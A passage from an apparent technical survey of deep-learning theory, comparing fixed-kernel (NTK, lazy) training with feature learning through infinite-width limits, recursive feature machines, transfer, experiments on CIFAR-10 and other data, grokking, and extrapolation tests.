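| 10 | 0.01 | 100.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

As A shrinks, the similarity approaches 1/3. Training has made the two inputs alike because they agree on the relevant coordinate. At A = 10 the network learns the same function, but w₁ only has to move by 0.1, and the kernel stays almost exactly as it was. (A can't be zero, because then nothing moves at all. Near zero the parameters first have to grow exponentially from their tiny starting values, so training takes a time proportional to log(1/A).)

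All three networks end up computing x₁, so you can't tell them apart by their outputs. The difference appears if training continues on something new, and in other architectures it can appear immediately. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, describe an earlier analysis of toy networks. In that analysis, a large starting scale selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and a small starting scale selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

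For the photographs with the larger word, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are the gradient-descent solution worked out earlier. They give an output of 0.60 for the unsmiling face marked HAPPY, whose input is (2, −1). The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are (0.5, 0), and they give an output of 1 for the same face. With these weights, the feature-learning network ignores the expression. Feature learning can therefore make a network more confident in the wrong reading of a concept if that reading is easier to learn.

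### Yang and Hu's division of infinite-width limits

A network can still learn features at infinite width if its output is scaled by 1/m instead of 1/√m and the learning rate is raised to match. In the earlier example with 10,000 hidden units, each unit had to move by only about 0.01 to change the output by 1. With the factor 1/m, or 0.0001, each unit must move by about 1, however many units there are. Researchers call the resulting infinite-width limit the mean-field limit.

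Yang and Hu classify all such choices for fully connected networks of any depth. For each layer, they let the multiplier on the weights and the spread of the starting weights be any power of the width n, and likewise for the learning rate. Some choices make the activities or outputs blow up, and others leave the function stuck at its starting point. For the rest, they calculate an exponent r such that training changes the activities in the last hidden layer by an amount of order n⁻ʳ. They prove that only two cases remain:

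- If r = 0, the network learns features in the limit, and the similarities between inputs in the last hidden layer change too.
- If r is positive, the features stay fixed, and training is gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

The NTK scaling has r = ½. The standard scaling used in common software also has r = ½, because its learning rate must shrink like 1/n to keep training stable as the width n grows. Yang and Hu propose a modified scaling, the maximal update parametrization, which has r = 0 and lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable.

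The division needs proof because an infinitely wide network could conceivably keep its features fixed while its output follows a more complicated rule, such as one with the higher-order corrections that appear at finite width. The theorem rules this out. It requires a nonlinear activation function, and the proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation to the ReLU. The division fails in a linear network with one hidden layer where only the first layer trains, because the features change but the kernel stays fixed.

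The theorem also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows, and it applies only in the infinite-width limit. A network of finite width can learn features under the standard scaling. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, for which a nonlinear analogue of kernel gradient descent replaces the kernel regime.

### Why a fixed kernel needs more examples

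If the label depends on a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional space, a network that can find those directions needs far fewer examples than a fixed kernel. A case with one hidden direction is enough to show the full argument.

Let the inputs be spread evenly over a sphere in d = 100 dimensions. The label depends only on z = u · x, the position along an unknown direction u, with the sphere scaled so that z has mean square 1. Specifically,

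y = (z + q(z))/√2

where q is a cubic polynomial that also has mean square 1 and is uncorrelated with z. Half the variance of the label comes from the linear part and half from the cubic part.

A kernel machine can only combine the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. The inputs alone therefore confine it to a space of functions with at most n dimensions. The possible cubic parts, one for each direction u, are spread evenly over the spherical harmonics of degree 3, a space with 171,600 dimensions. Averaged over all u, a space of n dimensions can therefore capture at most n/171,600 of the cubic part.

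The argument so far applies to any fixed kernel, including one that happens to suit a particular u. A rotation-symmetric kernel, like that of a very wide fully connected network, cannot favour any direction. Rotating u and the inputs together does not change its expected error, so the bound holds for every u. With 10,000 examples, the kernel machine captures at most 6% of the cubic part and leaves at least 47% of the label's variance unexplained. For a polynomial of degree k, the number of dimensions grows roughly like dᵏ/k!.

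Gradient descent on the hidden layer gets around the bound because it uses the labels to choose the functions. If tanh units start with zero input weights and random output weights, the first step moves each unit's input weights in proportion to the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. This average is close to u/√2, because the label correlates with x only along u, through its linear part. The sampling noise has length about √(d/n), which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples, so each unit's input weights point within about 8 degrees of u or −u.

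The next step gives the units random biases and trains only the output weights. Every unit now responds only to the input's position along the estimated direction, and fitting a cubic in one variable takes a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. Because the estimated direction is off by 8 degrees, an error of about 4% of the variance remains, compared with at least 47% for the kernel. Overall, the number of examples required grows like d instead of d³.

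This two-stage schedule is simpler than ordinary training, and it relies on the linear part of the label. If y were q(z) alone, the average of yᵢxᵢ would be pure noise, and gradient descent would have to find u another way, with many more examples. The advantage also disappears if the label depends on all the input's coordinates in no particular pattern.

An experiment by Chizat and colleagues shows the same effect when all the weights are trained together. They used a network of three hidden units to label 100-dimensional inputs, then trained a network of 50 units on 1,000 examples. The test error rose with the scale of the starting weights until it levelled off at the linearized network's error. In both the proof and the experiment, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the results concern how many examples a learner needs, not how it treats an unusual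 input.

### Recursive feature machines

A kernel machine can learn features too, if it is allowed to revise its kernel. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built one called the recursive feature machine. It measures distance with a table of numbers M, which says how much each input coordinate, or combination of coordinates, counts:

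K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)))

The algorithm is short:

1. Set M to the identity, so that all coordinates count equally.
2. Fit a predictor f to the labels by kernel regression with K_M.
3. At each training input, take the gradient of f with respect to the input (not the parameters). Multiply this gradient by its own transpose, and average the resulting tables over the training set. The average is the new M.
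4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.

The table in step 3 is the average gradient outer product. It is large in directions where a small change in the input changes the prediction a lot. If the first predictor depends even slightly more on the word than on the expression, the second kernel weights the word more, and the second predictor depends on it more strongly.

A linear version makes the effect easy to calculate. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine with kernel xᵀB²x′, a penalty λ on large output weights and a small constant ε that keeps every direction's weight in the kernel above zero. After fitting weights F, the machine sets B² to the square root of FᵀF + εI. Suppose the inputs are whitened and the target is x₁, as before, with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001. The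 first fit gives the first coordinate a weight of 1/1.1 = 0.909 and the second a weight of 0. The new kernel then weights the coordinates by 0.909 and 0.01, and the normalized similarity of (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises from 0 to 0.98, compared with at most 1/3 in the two-layer network.

Cheng and colleagues prove that for whitened inputs and unlimited data, the first update finds exactly the directions that matter, and later updates only adjust their weights. With n examples in d dimensions, the learned table stays within order √(d/n) of this ideal at every round, even though each round reuses the same data and errors could have built up. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) had already connected the linear machine with an older method that finds sparse solutions by alternating between fitting and reweighting. These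 results do not cover the labelled photographs of faces, where word and expression always go together and the inputs are far from whitened.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that in a trained fully connected network, the matrix WᵀW for each layer's weights W is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. They call this the deep neural feature ansatz. For four tasks on photographs of faces, including whether the person is smiling, the two matrices had correlations of 0.97 or more in the first layer. Across 121 smaller datasets and five layers, the median correlations were above 0.85.

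The proofs cover only special cases of the conjecture, such as a single training example, a single gradient step from zero, and a two-layer linear network with fixed output weights. Another theorem covers deep ReLU networks if every layer above the one being studied is random and infinitely wide. No proof covers the case people care about, a nonlinear network with all its layers trained together for many steps.

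*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) argues that the basic mathematics of training does not force the ansatz to hold. It uses the fact that the loss has zero gradient at convergence to derive a different relation. An adaptive kernel machine that uses this relation also matches the best results on tabular data and reproduces several behaviours of neural networks. The success of recursive feature machines is therefore weak evidence for the ansatz in particular, and better evidence for the broader view that learning features amounts to learning the kernel. That view also fits Domingos's formula, though he took the formula as a reason to doubt that networks discover representations.

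On the 121 datasets, recursive feature machines had an average accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without relearning, 82.7% for the NTK and 79.4% for ordinary neural networks. Relearning therefore added a modest 1.6 percentage points. M can only stretch, shrink and mix the raw inputs, so it can't detect a smile that might appear anywhere in the picture, a task that requires several layers.

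Learned metrics pick up accidental cues, as the ansatz predicts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell trucks from planes in pictures with a small star in the corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The first layer came to rely on the star alone. Another network detected lipstick with 91% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.

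### The dispute over transfer

Practitioners often train a network on a task that has plenty of data, then adapt it to another that has little. A post on the forum LessWrong, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, argues that the kernel picture cannot explain why this works. (GP stands for Gaussian process, the random function that an infinitely wide network computes before training.) Since no hidden unit changes in the infinite-width limit, a unit that detects cars would have to exist at random initialization, which is very unlikely. The post concludes that nothing useful can carry over to a second task.

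A commenter, johnswentworth, raised two good objections. First, features may be combinations of many units, and a combination can change even if each unit's change vanishes. Second, a fixed kernel doesn't rule out transfer, because many functions fit the second task's labels, and which one the network learns depends on where training starts.

The post's author conceded part of this and now claims that a fixed kernel transfers as little as possible. It can carry over the function learned on the first task, but not the information that a feature is relevant. If eyes mattered in the first task, the old function helps with the second only if eyes relate to the answer in the same way, and it does harm if the relation is reversed.

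To illustrate the restated claim, suppose the small network has learned x₁ and is then given one labelled example of a second task, at the input (1, 1). The second task is either x₁ again or its opposite, −x₁. The table gives the prediction for (1, −1) after fitting this example with the kernel held fixed. The learned kernel is the one for tiny A.

| What carries over | Same rule (correct answer 1) | Opposite rule (correct answer −1) |
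|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The old function only | 1 | 1 |
| The learned kernel only | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Both | 1 | 0.33 |

The old function is perfect for the same rule and exactly wrong for the opposite one. The learned kernel helps a little with both rules, because it encodes that the first coordinate matters but not in which direction.

Yang and Hu prove the strong version of the claim for the most common kind of transfer, which replaces the old output layer with a new one. In a kernel limit, pretraining is no better than random initialization for this kind of transfer, even if all the layers continue to train. Discarding the output layer discards the learned function, and pretraining doesn't change the kernel. Their theorem doesn't rule out transfer when the output layer is kept, which agrees with johnswentworth's second objection. In their experiments on learning new characters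 from a few examples, where the layer is kept, the kernel limit still did much worse than the feature-learning limit. *Tensor Programs IVb* finds that pretraining remains useless in the kernel-like regime with adaptive optimizers.

johnswentworth eventually moved some way towards the post's position, after seeing a comparison in which real networks outperformed their kernels by more on harder tasks.

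### Features in the lazy regime

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, make a more formal version of the first objection, about combinations of units. They argue that the features of lazy networks do change. If each of n units changes by about 1/√n, the sum of the squared changes is about n × 1/n = 1, however wide the layer is. They prove that the dot product of two inputs' activities in the last hidden layer changes during training, even in the limit.

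This does not contradict Yang and Hu, who divide the dot product by n. Without that division, the dot product grows in proportion to n, so a bounded change shrinks toward zero as a fraction of it. With 10,000 units of typical activity 1, the dot product of an input with itself is about 10,000, and a change of about 1 is one ten-thousandth of that. Whether such a change counts as feature learning depends on whether any later part of the network can use it.

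The use seems limited, judging by their own equation. In a network with one output, each hidden unit changes by its output weight times a function of the input that is the same for all the units. That function is the lower layers' contribution to what the network has learned to output. So the feature that remains at infinite width is essentially part of the old function, and keeping it gives the kind of transfer in the second row of the table, not the third.

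St-Arnaud and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text. The last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. The largest change in any single unit also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, whereas in a lazy network it should fall as the width grows. These networks evidently did not follow the lazy limit closely, so the measurements are poor evidence about it.

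The paper has a stronger case against Yang and Hu's best-known demonstration, in which an infinitely wide kernel network learned essentially random representations of words. That network had one hidden layer and a linear activation function, and each word had its own input entry, so no two words started with anything in common. A deeper ReLU network would at least start with correlated representations. However, St-Arnaud and colleagues go too far in saying that Yang and Hu's theoretical results also depend on linear activations, because the theorem that divides the limits assumes nonlinear ones.

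### The theory in 2026

For a fixed kernel, formulas give the whole course of training and the final prediction on any input. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* that the feature-learning regime has no comparable tools. Zhao (2026) warns in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features. The physicist Halverson (2026) writes in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that experiment in the field is far ahead of theory.

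Some of the new results show that conclusions from the kernel regime can fail when a network learns features. Practitioners commonly penalize large parameters, as mentioned earlier, or penalize the parameters' distance from their starting point. With a fixed kernel, the distance penalty leaves the solution that gradient flow selects unchanged as the penalty's strength goes to zero. Whittle and colleagues prove that with feature learning, both penalties shift the solution however weak they are. The penalties move the parameters in directions that keep the outputs on the training examples the same but can change the outputs elsewhere.

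In the two-layer network, adding the penalty ½c(a² + |w|²) with a very small c makes the previously conserved quantity a² − |w|² decay as exp(−2ct). A network that starts lazy, at A = 10, still fits the labels almost at once with its kernel intact. But over a time of order 1/c, a² and |w|² become equal, and the similarity of (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises from 0.00005 to 1/3 while the output barely changes. The starting scale therefore determines the regime only while nothing else moves the parameters. Whittle and colleagues propose instead penalizing the squared length of the path that the parameters have travelled, which under gradient flow amounts to stopping early.

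Other work analyses the trained network without following how training produced it. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between training error and expected error using the network's gradients after training, where earlier bounds used the gradients at initialization. The bound is small if training has compressed these gradients into a few tight clusters, so that the network treats many examples as nearly alike. Expected error here means the error on fresh, noisy labels for the same inputs, so the theorem limits how far the network has fitted the noise in its training labels but not how it behaves on new inputs.

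## Experiments comparing networks with their kernels

Researchers train a network and a fixed-kernel counterpart on the same data to find out what the network gains by learning its own similarity. The counterpart uses either the infinite-width NTK of the same architecture or the network's own tangent kernel before training, known as its empirical kernel. Most direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2022. They use small images because researchers must compute the kernel for every pair of examples. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, typically needed about 1,200 GPU hours to compute one convolutional kernel for all the pairs in CIFAR-10. The accuracies below are for test examples from the same source as the training examples.

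### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks of five depths, with 1,024 filters per layer, to their exact infinite-width kernels. Both used squared loss and no common aids such as altered copies of the training images. The best kernel reached 77% accuracy.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
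| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels perform better than the networks at the shallowest depth and worse at the greatest. Without pooling, the network gains almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while the kernel gains nothing. The 3-layer network without pooling never fitted all its training images, which may account for some of its deficit. Lee and colleagues suggest that the kernel fails to gain because, without pooling, sharing filters across positions has no effect on the outputs at infinite width. They conjecture that a network can exploit the sharing only far from the kernel regime.

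Their own study covers three architectures on CIFAR-10. In the basic version they trained with small steps and no penalty on large weights.

| Architecture | Network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 2,048 units | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, no pooling | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, pooling | 80% | 84% | 77% |

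The first two networks trail their kernels because they retain a random remnant of their initial function, as the middle column shows. Averaging 64 networks with different random starts nearly removes this remnant, and the average is as accurate as the kernel. Subtracting the initial function from a single fully connected network also raises its accuracy, from 48% to 53%. The network with pooling is more accurate than its kernel even without averaging, and averaging widens the gap.

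Which method performs better also depends on training and preprocessing. Under the NTK scaling, the network without pooling reached 61%. Adding a penalty on large weights and stopping early raised this to 76%, well above its kernel. Preprocessing the images to reduce correlations between pixels also raised the pooled kernel from 77% to 83%, within two points of a network given the same images.

Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler fixed kernel, which results from training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network. It usually did slightly better than the NTK. So at infinite width, training the lower layers did not improve accuracy on these tasks, even though those layers contribute a large part of the NTK.

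### Does the gap grow with the difficulty of the task?

In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained two well-known convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much larger AlexNet, alongside their linearizations. The gap between network and kernel was 0.5 points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on photographs of ten kinds of snake from ImageNet, a large image collection. In the comments on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, the post's author cited this comparison, which moved johnswentworth towards the post's position.

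| Network and data | Width | Linearized accuracy | Network accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | Ordinary | 93.2% | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| LeNet on MNIST | 60 times | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 42.3% | 62.5% | 20.2 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 60 times | 65.6% | 78.8% | 13.2 |
| AlexNet on snakes | Ordinary | 35.2% | 53.8% | 18.6 |
| AlexNet on snakes | 4 times | 39.2% | 57.0% | 17.8 |

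The figures in the comment come from the widened networks. At ordinary width, the gap is slightly larger on CIFAR-10 than on the snakes. The increase from 13 to 18 also compares a network widened 60 times with a different one widened only 4 times, and greater width is known to shrink the gap. With 500 test snakes and a single run per network, each snake accuracy is uncertain by about two points. The gap does grow a lot from MNIST to CIFAR-10 at both widths, and this is the only step to a harder task that keeps the network the same.

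Part of each gap arose because the linearized networks couldn't fit their training data, which is a separate problem from the quality of the similarity. At ordinary width, linearized LeNet classified only 43% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. It has about 60,000 parameters with which to satisfy 500,000 equations, one for each of ten outputs on 50,000 images. The lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues had a similar problem. Exact kernel regression avoids it, which may be why Arora and colleagues found smaller gaps.

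### How error falls with more data

A gap in accuracy at one training-set size can shrink or reverse at another. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore measures how quickly the error falls as examples are added. If the error with n examples is proportional to n⁻ᵝ, the exponent β measures how efficiently a method uses data. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in computer-generated pictures resembling those in CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network with 64 filters in its first layer.

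| Method | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical kernel before training | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

So the network's relative advantage grows with the amount of training data. Its exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 with widths from 16 to 1,024 filters, with the learning rate tripled or cut to a tenth, without momentum, and with the whole training set used at each step. The infinite-width NTK's exponent stayed near 0.21 throughout.

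Since all three methods must agree at infinite width, a network that beats its kernel must eventually get worse as it widens. Vyas and colleagues found that, with 4,000 training pictures, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. On a second task, judging whether a photographed house number was odd or even, they could test networks with up to 4,096 filters, and the rise in error was clearer. The equivalence with a fixed kernel holds when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice it is usually much smaller, so ordinary networks are far from meeting the theorems' conditions.

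### Watching the kernel change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel of a 20-layer residual network over 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treated the kernel's similarities among training images as one long vector and measured how much its direction changed between two points in training. The direction changed quickly in the first few epochs, then more slowly, at a roughly constant speed. The same pattern appeared when they kept the learning rate constant, so the usual practice of lowering the rate late in training didn't cause it.

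Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training and continued training the copies with different random batches. Copies made at the very beginning ended in separate low-loss regions, with high error on the straight line between their parameters. Copies made after two or three epochs ended in the same region. The random choice of batches in the first epochs, when the network's similarity is changing fastest, can therefore affect which solution it reaches.

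To test the kernel learned by a given epoch, they stopped ordinary training there, linearized the network and trained the linearization. Starting after three or four epochs instead of at initialization cut the test error to a third or less. Starting after 30 to 90 epochs gave the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. This test slightly overstates how good the kernel is, because the linearized network also starts with the function the network has already learned.

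Vyas and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they dropped the network's output and fitted the extracted kernel to the labels from scratch. The kernel hardly improved for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch. The kernel's test error then fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no slowdown up to epoch 32, when the training error had dropped below 5%. They conclude that kernel learning does not have a rapid early phase followed by a slow one.

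The two papers disagree largely because they use different axes, as they partly acknowledge. If the error falls as 1/√t, it halves between epochs 1 and 4, again by epoch 16 and again by epoch 64. This looks like a steep drop and then a plateau on ordinary axes, but like steady progress on logarithmic ones. The papers also measure different things, and a similarity table can change slowly while its remaining changes still matter for accuracy. Both papers' results contradict the assumption that the kernel is fixed.

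### Kernels taken after training

An after-kernel, which is a kernel extracted from a fully trained network, can be used to test whether the learned similarity accounts for what the network does. If the network's last layer is linear, some set of weights on its final gradients reproduces its output exactly, as explained earlier. Kernel regression may find different weights, because it picks the smallest ones that fit the labels.

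In practice the after-kernel does about as well as the trained network. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on n pictures, extracted their after-kernels and fitted these to the same n pictures. The kernels' errors closely matched the networks' at every n. Fitting the after-kernels to n fresh pictures gave nearly the same error curve, so their performance wasn't simply due to reusing the labels that had shaped them during training.

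The after-kernel also depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues fitted after-kernels to 500 pictures each time, and accuracy kept rising as the network's training set grew, up to about a million pictures. No kernel taken from a network and then held fixed improved with data as fast as the network did. Kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 pictures had exponents of only about 0.10, lower than that of the kernel at initialization, presumably because they already contain much of what could be learned from more pictures of this kind. The network is more efficient because it keeps revising its similarity as the data grow.

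*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) trains the similarity directly. It uses a formula that estimates a kernel's test error from the training set alone, and adjusts a network's parameters to lower that estimate for its tangent kernel. The training does not fit the network's own output to the labels. On a synthetic task with 1,000 examples, where the answer depended on a single direction among ten inputs, the directly trained kernel had the lowest error, followed by the after-kernel of an ordinary network and then the network itself. Using the after-kernel only to correct the network's remaining errors gave worse results than using the after-kernel alone. Schwab and colleagues take this to mean that the network's output is redundant once its kernel is known.

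On the 121 small datasets used to test recursive feature machines, the directly trained kernels averaged 85.5% accuracy and the after-kernels 85.1%, about the same as the recursive feature machines. These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because Schwab and colleagues report the best test score over a range of settings for their own kernels. They list a figure about six points lower for ordinary neural networks, but it comes from an earlier paper, so it doesn't show that after-kernels beat the networks they came from. The results suggest that a good similarity can be learned in several ways, and that plain kernel regression using such a similarity is enough on datasets of this size.

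### Tasks where a fixed kernel does as well or better

Learning features can also make a network worse. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained the same architectures with feature learning and with lazy training, on about 10,000 examples. Fully connected networks did better with lazy training on MNIST, handwritten letters, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10. A fully connected network also did better with feature learning on MNIST when each image was reduced to its components along the ten directions in which the images vary most, although the difference was small.

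Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, explain why feature learning can hurt. They study a two-layer ReLU network on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with a random target function that favours no direction. If s measures the smoothness of the target, the mean squared error falls as n⁻ᵝ with

β_lazy = min(2d, 2s)/(d − 1)

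β_feature = min(d + 2, 2s)/(d − 1)

For a rough target, 2s is the smallest term, so the two regimes perform equally well. For a very smooth target in ten dimensions, the exponents are 20/9 for lazy training and 12/9 for feature learning, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 170 and about 22, respectively. The derivation is heuristic, but the team's simulations support it.

The difference comes from how many hidden units the solution uses. A network that learns features ends up using at most about n distinct units, and each ReLU puts a sharp bend in the output. The kernel's solution combines infinitely many units, so its bends are softer. Using few units helps when the label depends on a few directions, as in the previous section's example with one hidden direction. Here no such directions exist, so using few units only makes the function rougher.

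Petrini and colleagues connect this to photographs. A slightly stretched picture of a horse is still a picture of a horse, so a good classifier's output should change little under small deformations. They found that the outputs of fully connected networks changed less under such deformations when the networks were trained lazily than when they learned features. Convolutional networks have some of this stability built in, which is consistent with their doing better when they learn features.

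*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) reports that linearized networks could rank some tasks by how hard they were for the full networks to learn, even when the two differed widely in accuracy. On some tasks, the full networks overfitted and did worse than the linearized ones, which the researchers traced mainly to the change in the kernel during training. The starting kernel is thus a useful guide to which tasks an architecture learns easily. Changing it can help or hurt, but usually helps convolutional networks on natural images.

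### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network reaches perfect training accuracy early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then improves on them abruptly. The standard example is modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The network trains on some of the possible pairs of numbers and has to give the sums of the others.

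The fixed kernel of a wide fully connected network can't learn this rule if each number has its own input entry. For a new pair (a, b), the kernel machine gives each possible answer c a score of the form u_c(a) + v_c(b), with any constant for that answer included in u_c. The sum of the correct answers' scores over all pairs contains every u_c(a) and every v_c(b) exactly once, and so does the sum of the scores of the answers that are one too high. The two sums are therefore equal, so the correct answer can't have the highest score for every pair. The kernel machine can still memorize the training pairs, because the kernel also has a term for exact matches.

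This is consistent with an account that Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics* (2023). In that account, the network first fits the training data with nearly its initial kernel, which amounts to memorizing. Its features keep changing slowly, and it generalizes once they suit the task.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar et al., 2024) reported that recursive feature machines also grok modular arithmetic. These machines have no hidden layers and no gradient descent on weights, so nothing in them corresponds to a network leaving the lazy regime. They fit the training labels in every round, and only the table M that defines their similarity changes between rounds, so their late jump in test accuracy must come from M. The finding supports the central idea of the lazy-to-rich account, that a model generalizes once its similarity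 is good enough, but it also shows that this can happen without the particular dynamics of neural networks.

Grokking doesn't always involve a learned similarity. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) cites earlier work that observed similar behaviour in linear regression, where the tangent kernel never changes. A simple calculation shows how this can happen in a linear predictor with many more weights than training examples, large random starting weights and a weak penalty that shrinks the weights at a rate of 0.001. The training errors vanish by about time 10, but in directions that the training inputs don't cover, only the penalty acts on the weights. If the correct output on new inputs is +1 or −1, and the leftover starting weights add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 × exp(−0.001t), test accuracy is 54%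 at time 10, 84% at time 2,300 and 99.9% at time 3,400. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore evidence of feature learning only on tasks that the starting kernel can't solve, such as modular addition.

Cullen and colleagues studied that task with numbers modulo 53, using two-layer networks of 1,024 units that square their inputs. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move in all directions away from a solution. A low value means that many nearby parameter settings fit almost equally well. Averaged over 100 random starts, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. They interpret the fall as a move from a complicated memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one. The coefficient is computed from training data alone, so it could indicate generalization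 without a test set.

Their formulas don't support this ordering, though. For these sizes, the formula for memorizing gives a coefficient of at most ½ × 53 × 1,024 ≈ 27,000, while the one for feature learning gives ½ × 1,024 × 158 ≈ 81,000. The two aren't comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. The feature-learning value would fall below 27,000 if the trained network effectively used fewer than about a third of its units, but the measured coefficient kept growing in proportion to the number of units. Only the measured curves therefore support the claim that the final solution is simpler. These curves are consistent with the lazy-to-rich account but don't test it directly, because the local learning coefficient doesn't measure the kernel.

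## Experiments on inputs unlike the training data

Other experiments use inputs unlike the network's training data, such as more complicated shapes, unfamiliar symbols and new combinations of features. Courtois and colleagues designed theirs to test whether Domingos's formula limits what a network can learn.

### Filling in shapes

In one experiment, a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales, was trained on 10,000 images to fill in the outline of a connected shape. Its score was the overlap between the predicted and correct shapes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The overlap was 99.80% on ordinary test shapes, and the network also filled some shapes that might confuse a person. On one still more complex shape, the overlap fell to 51%.

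Courtois and colleagues conclude that the network had not found the right method, because a simple one exists. Their example is to go along each row from left to right and fill a pixel if the number of outline pixels so far is odd. Taken literally, this rule fails wherever the outline runs along a row. If the first three outline pixels in a row are adjacent, for instance, it leaves the middle one empty. The conclusion still holds, because other methods work on any shape, such as colouring the background inwards from the edges of the image.

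A one-dimensional version avoids this problem because the odd-even rule defines the correct answer. The input is a string of 128 positions, a few of which are marked. The output at each position should be 1 if the number of marks up to that point is odd, and 0 otherwise. With ten marks there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible strings, and the networks trained on 10,000 of them.

Courtois and colleagues built a convolutional architecture that can carry out the rule exactly. For two bits u and v, the expression

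max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and it takes only two ReLU units. The architecture applies this step to neighbouring pairs, which halves the length of the string. After seven rounds one number remains, and it shows whether the total is odd. Whether training found the rule depended on small changes to the design:

| Architecture | Outcome of training |
|---|---|
| Matching structure, fewer than 8 features per position | Found the rule only when started very close to a solution calculated by hand |
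| Matching structure, 8 or more features | Found the rule; after training on 10 marks, the error on 20 marks was 10⁻⁷ |
| Same, with a wider filter in one layer | Did not converge |
| Same, with extra convolutional layers | After training on 10 marks, the error was 10⁻⁴ on 4 marks, 10⁻³ on 10 and 10⁻² on 20 |

The error in the last row followed the number of marks, not the distance from the training data, although the row is usually read as a failure that grows with that distance. The network was trained only on strings with 10 marks, but its error was lowest on strings with 4 marks and ten times higher on strings with 10.

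### Comparing with examples does not rule out extrapolation

The path-kernel formula covers both the runs that found the rule and those that did not. The two groups differ in the kernel the network learned. This counts against the inference by Courtois and colleagues that a trained network simply interpolates between known data.

A kernel machine can in fact apply the odd-even rule perfectly. Let p(x) be +1 if the string x has an even number of marks and −1 if the number is odd, and take the kernel

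K(x, x′) = p(x)p(x′)

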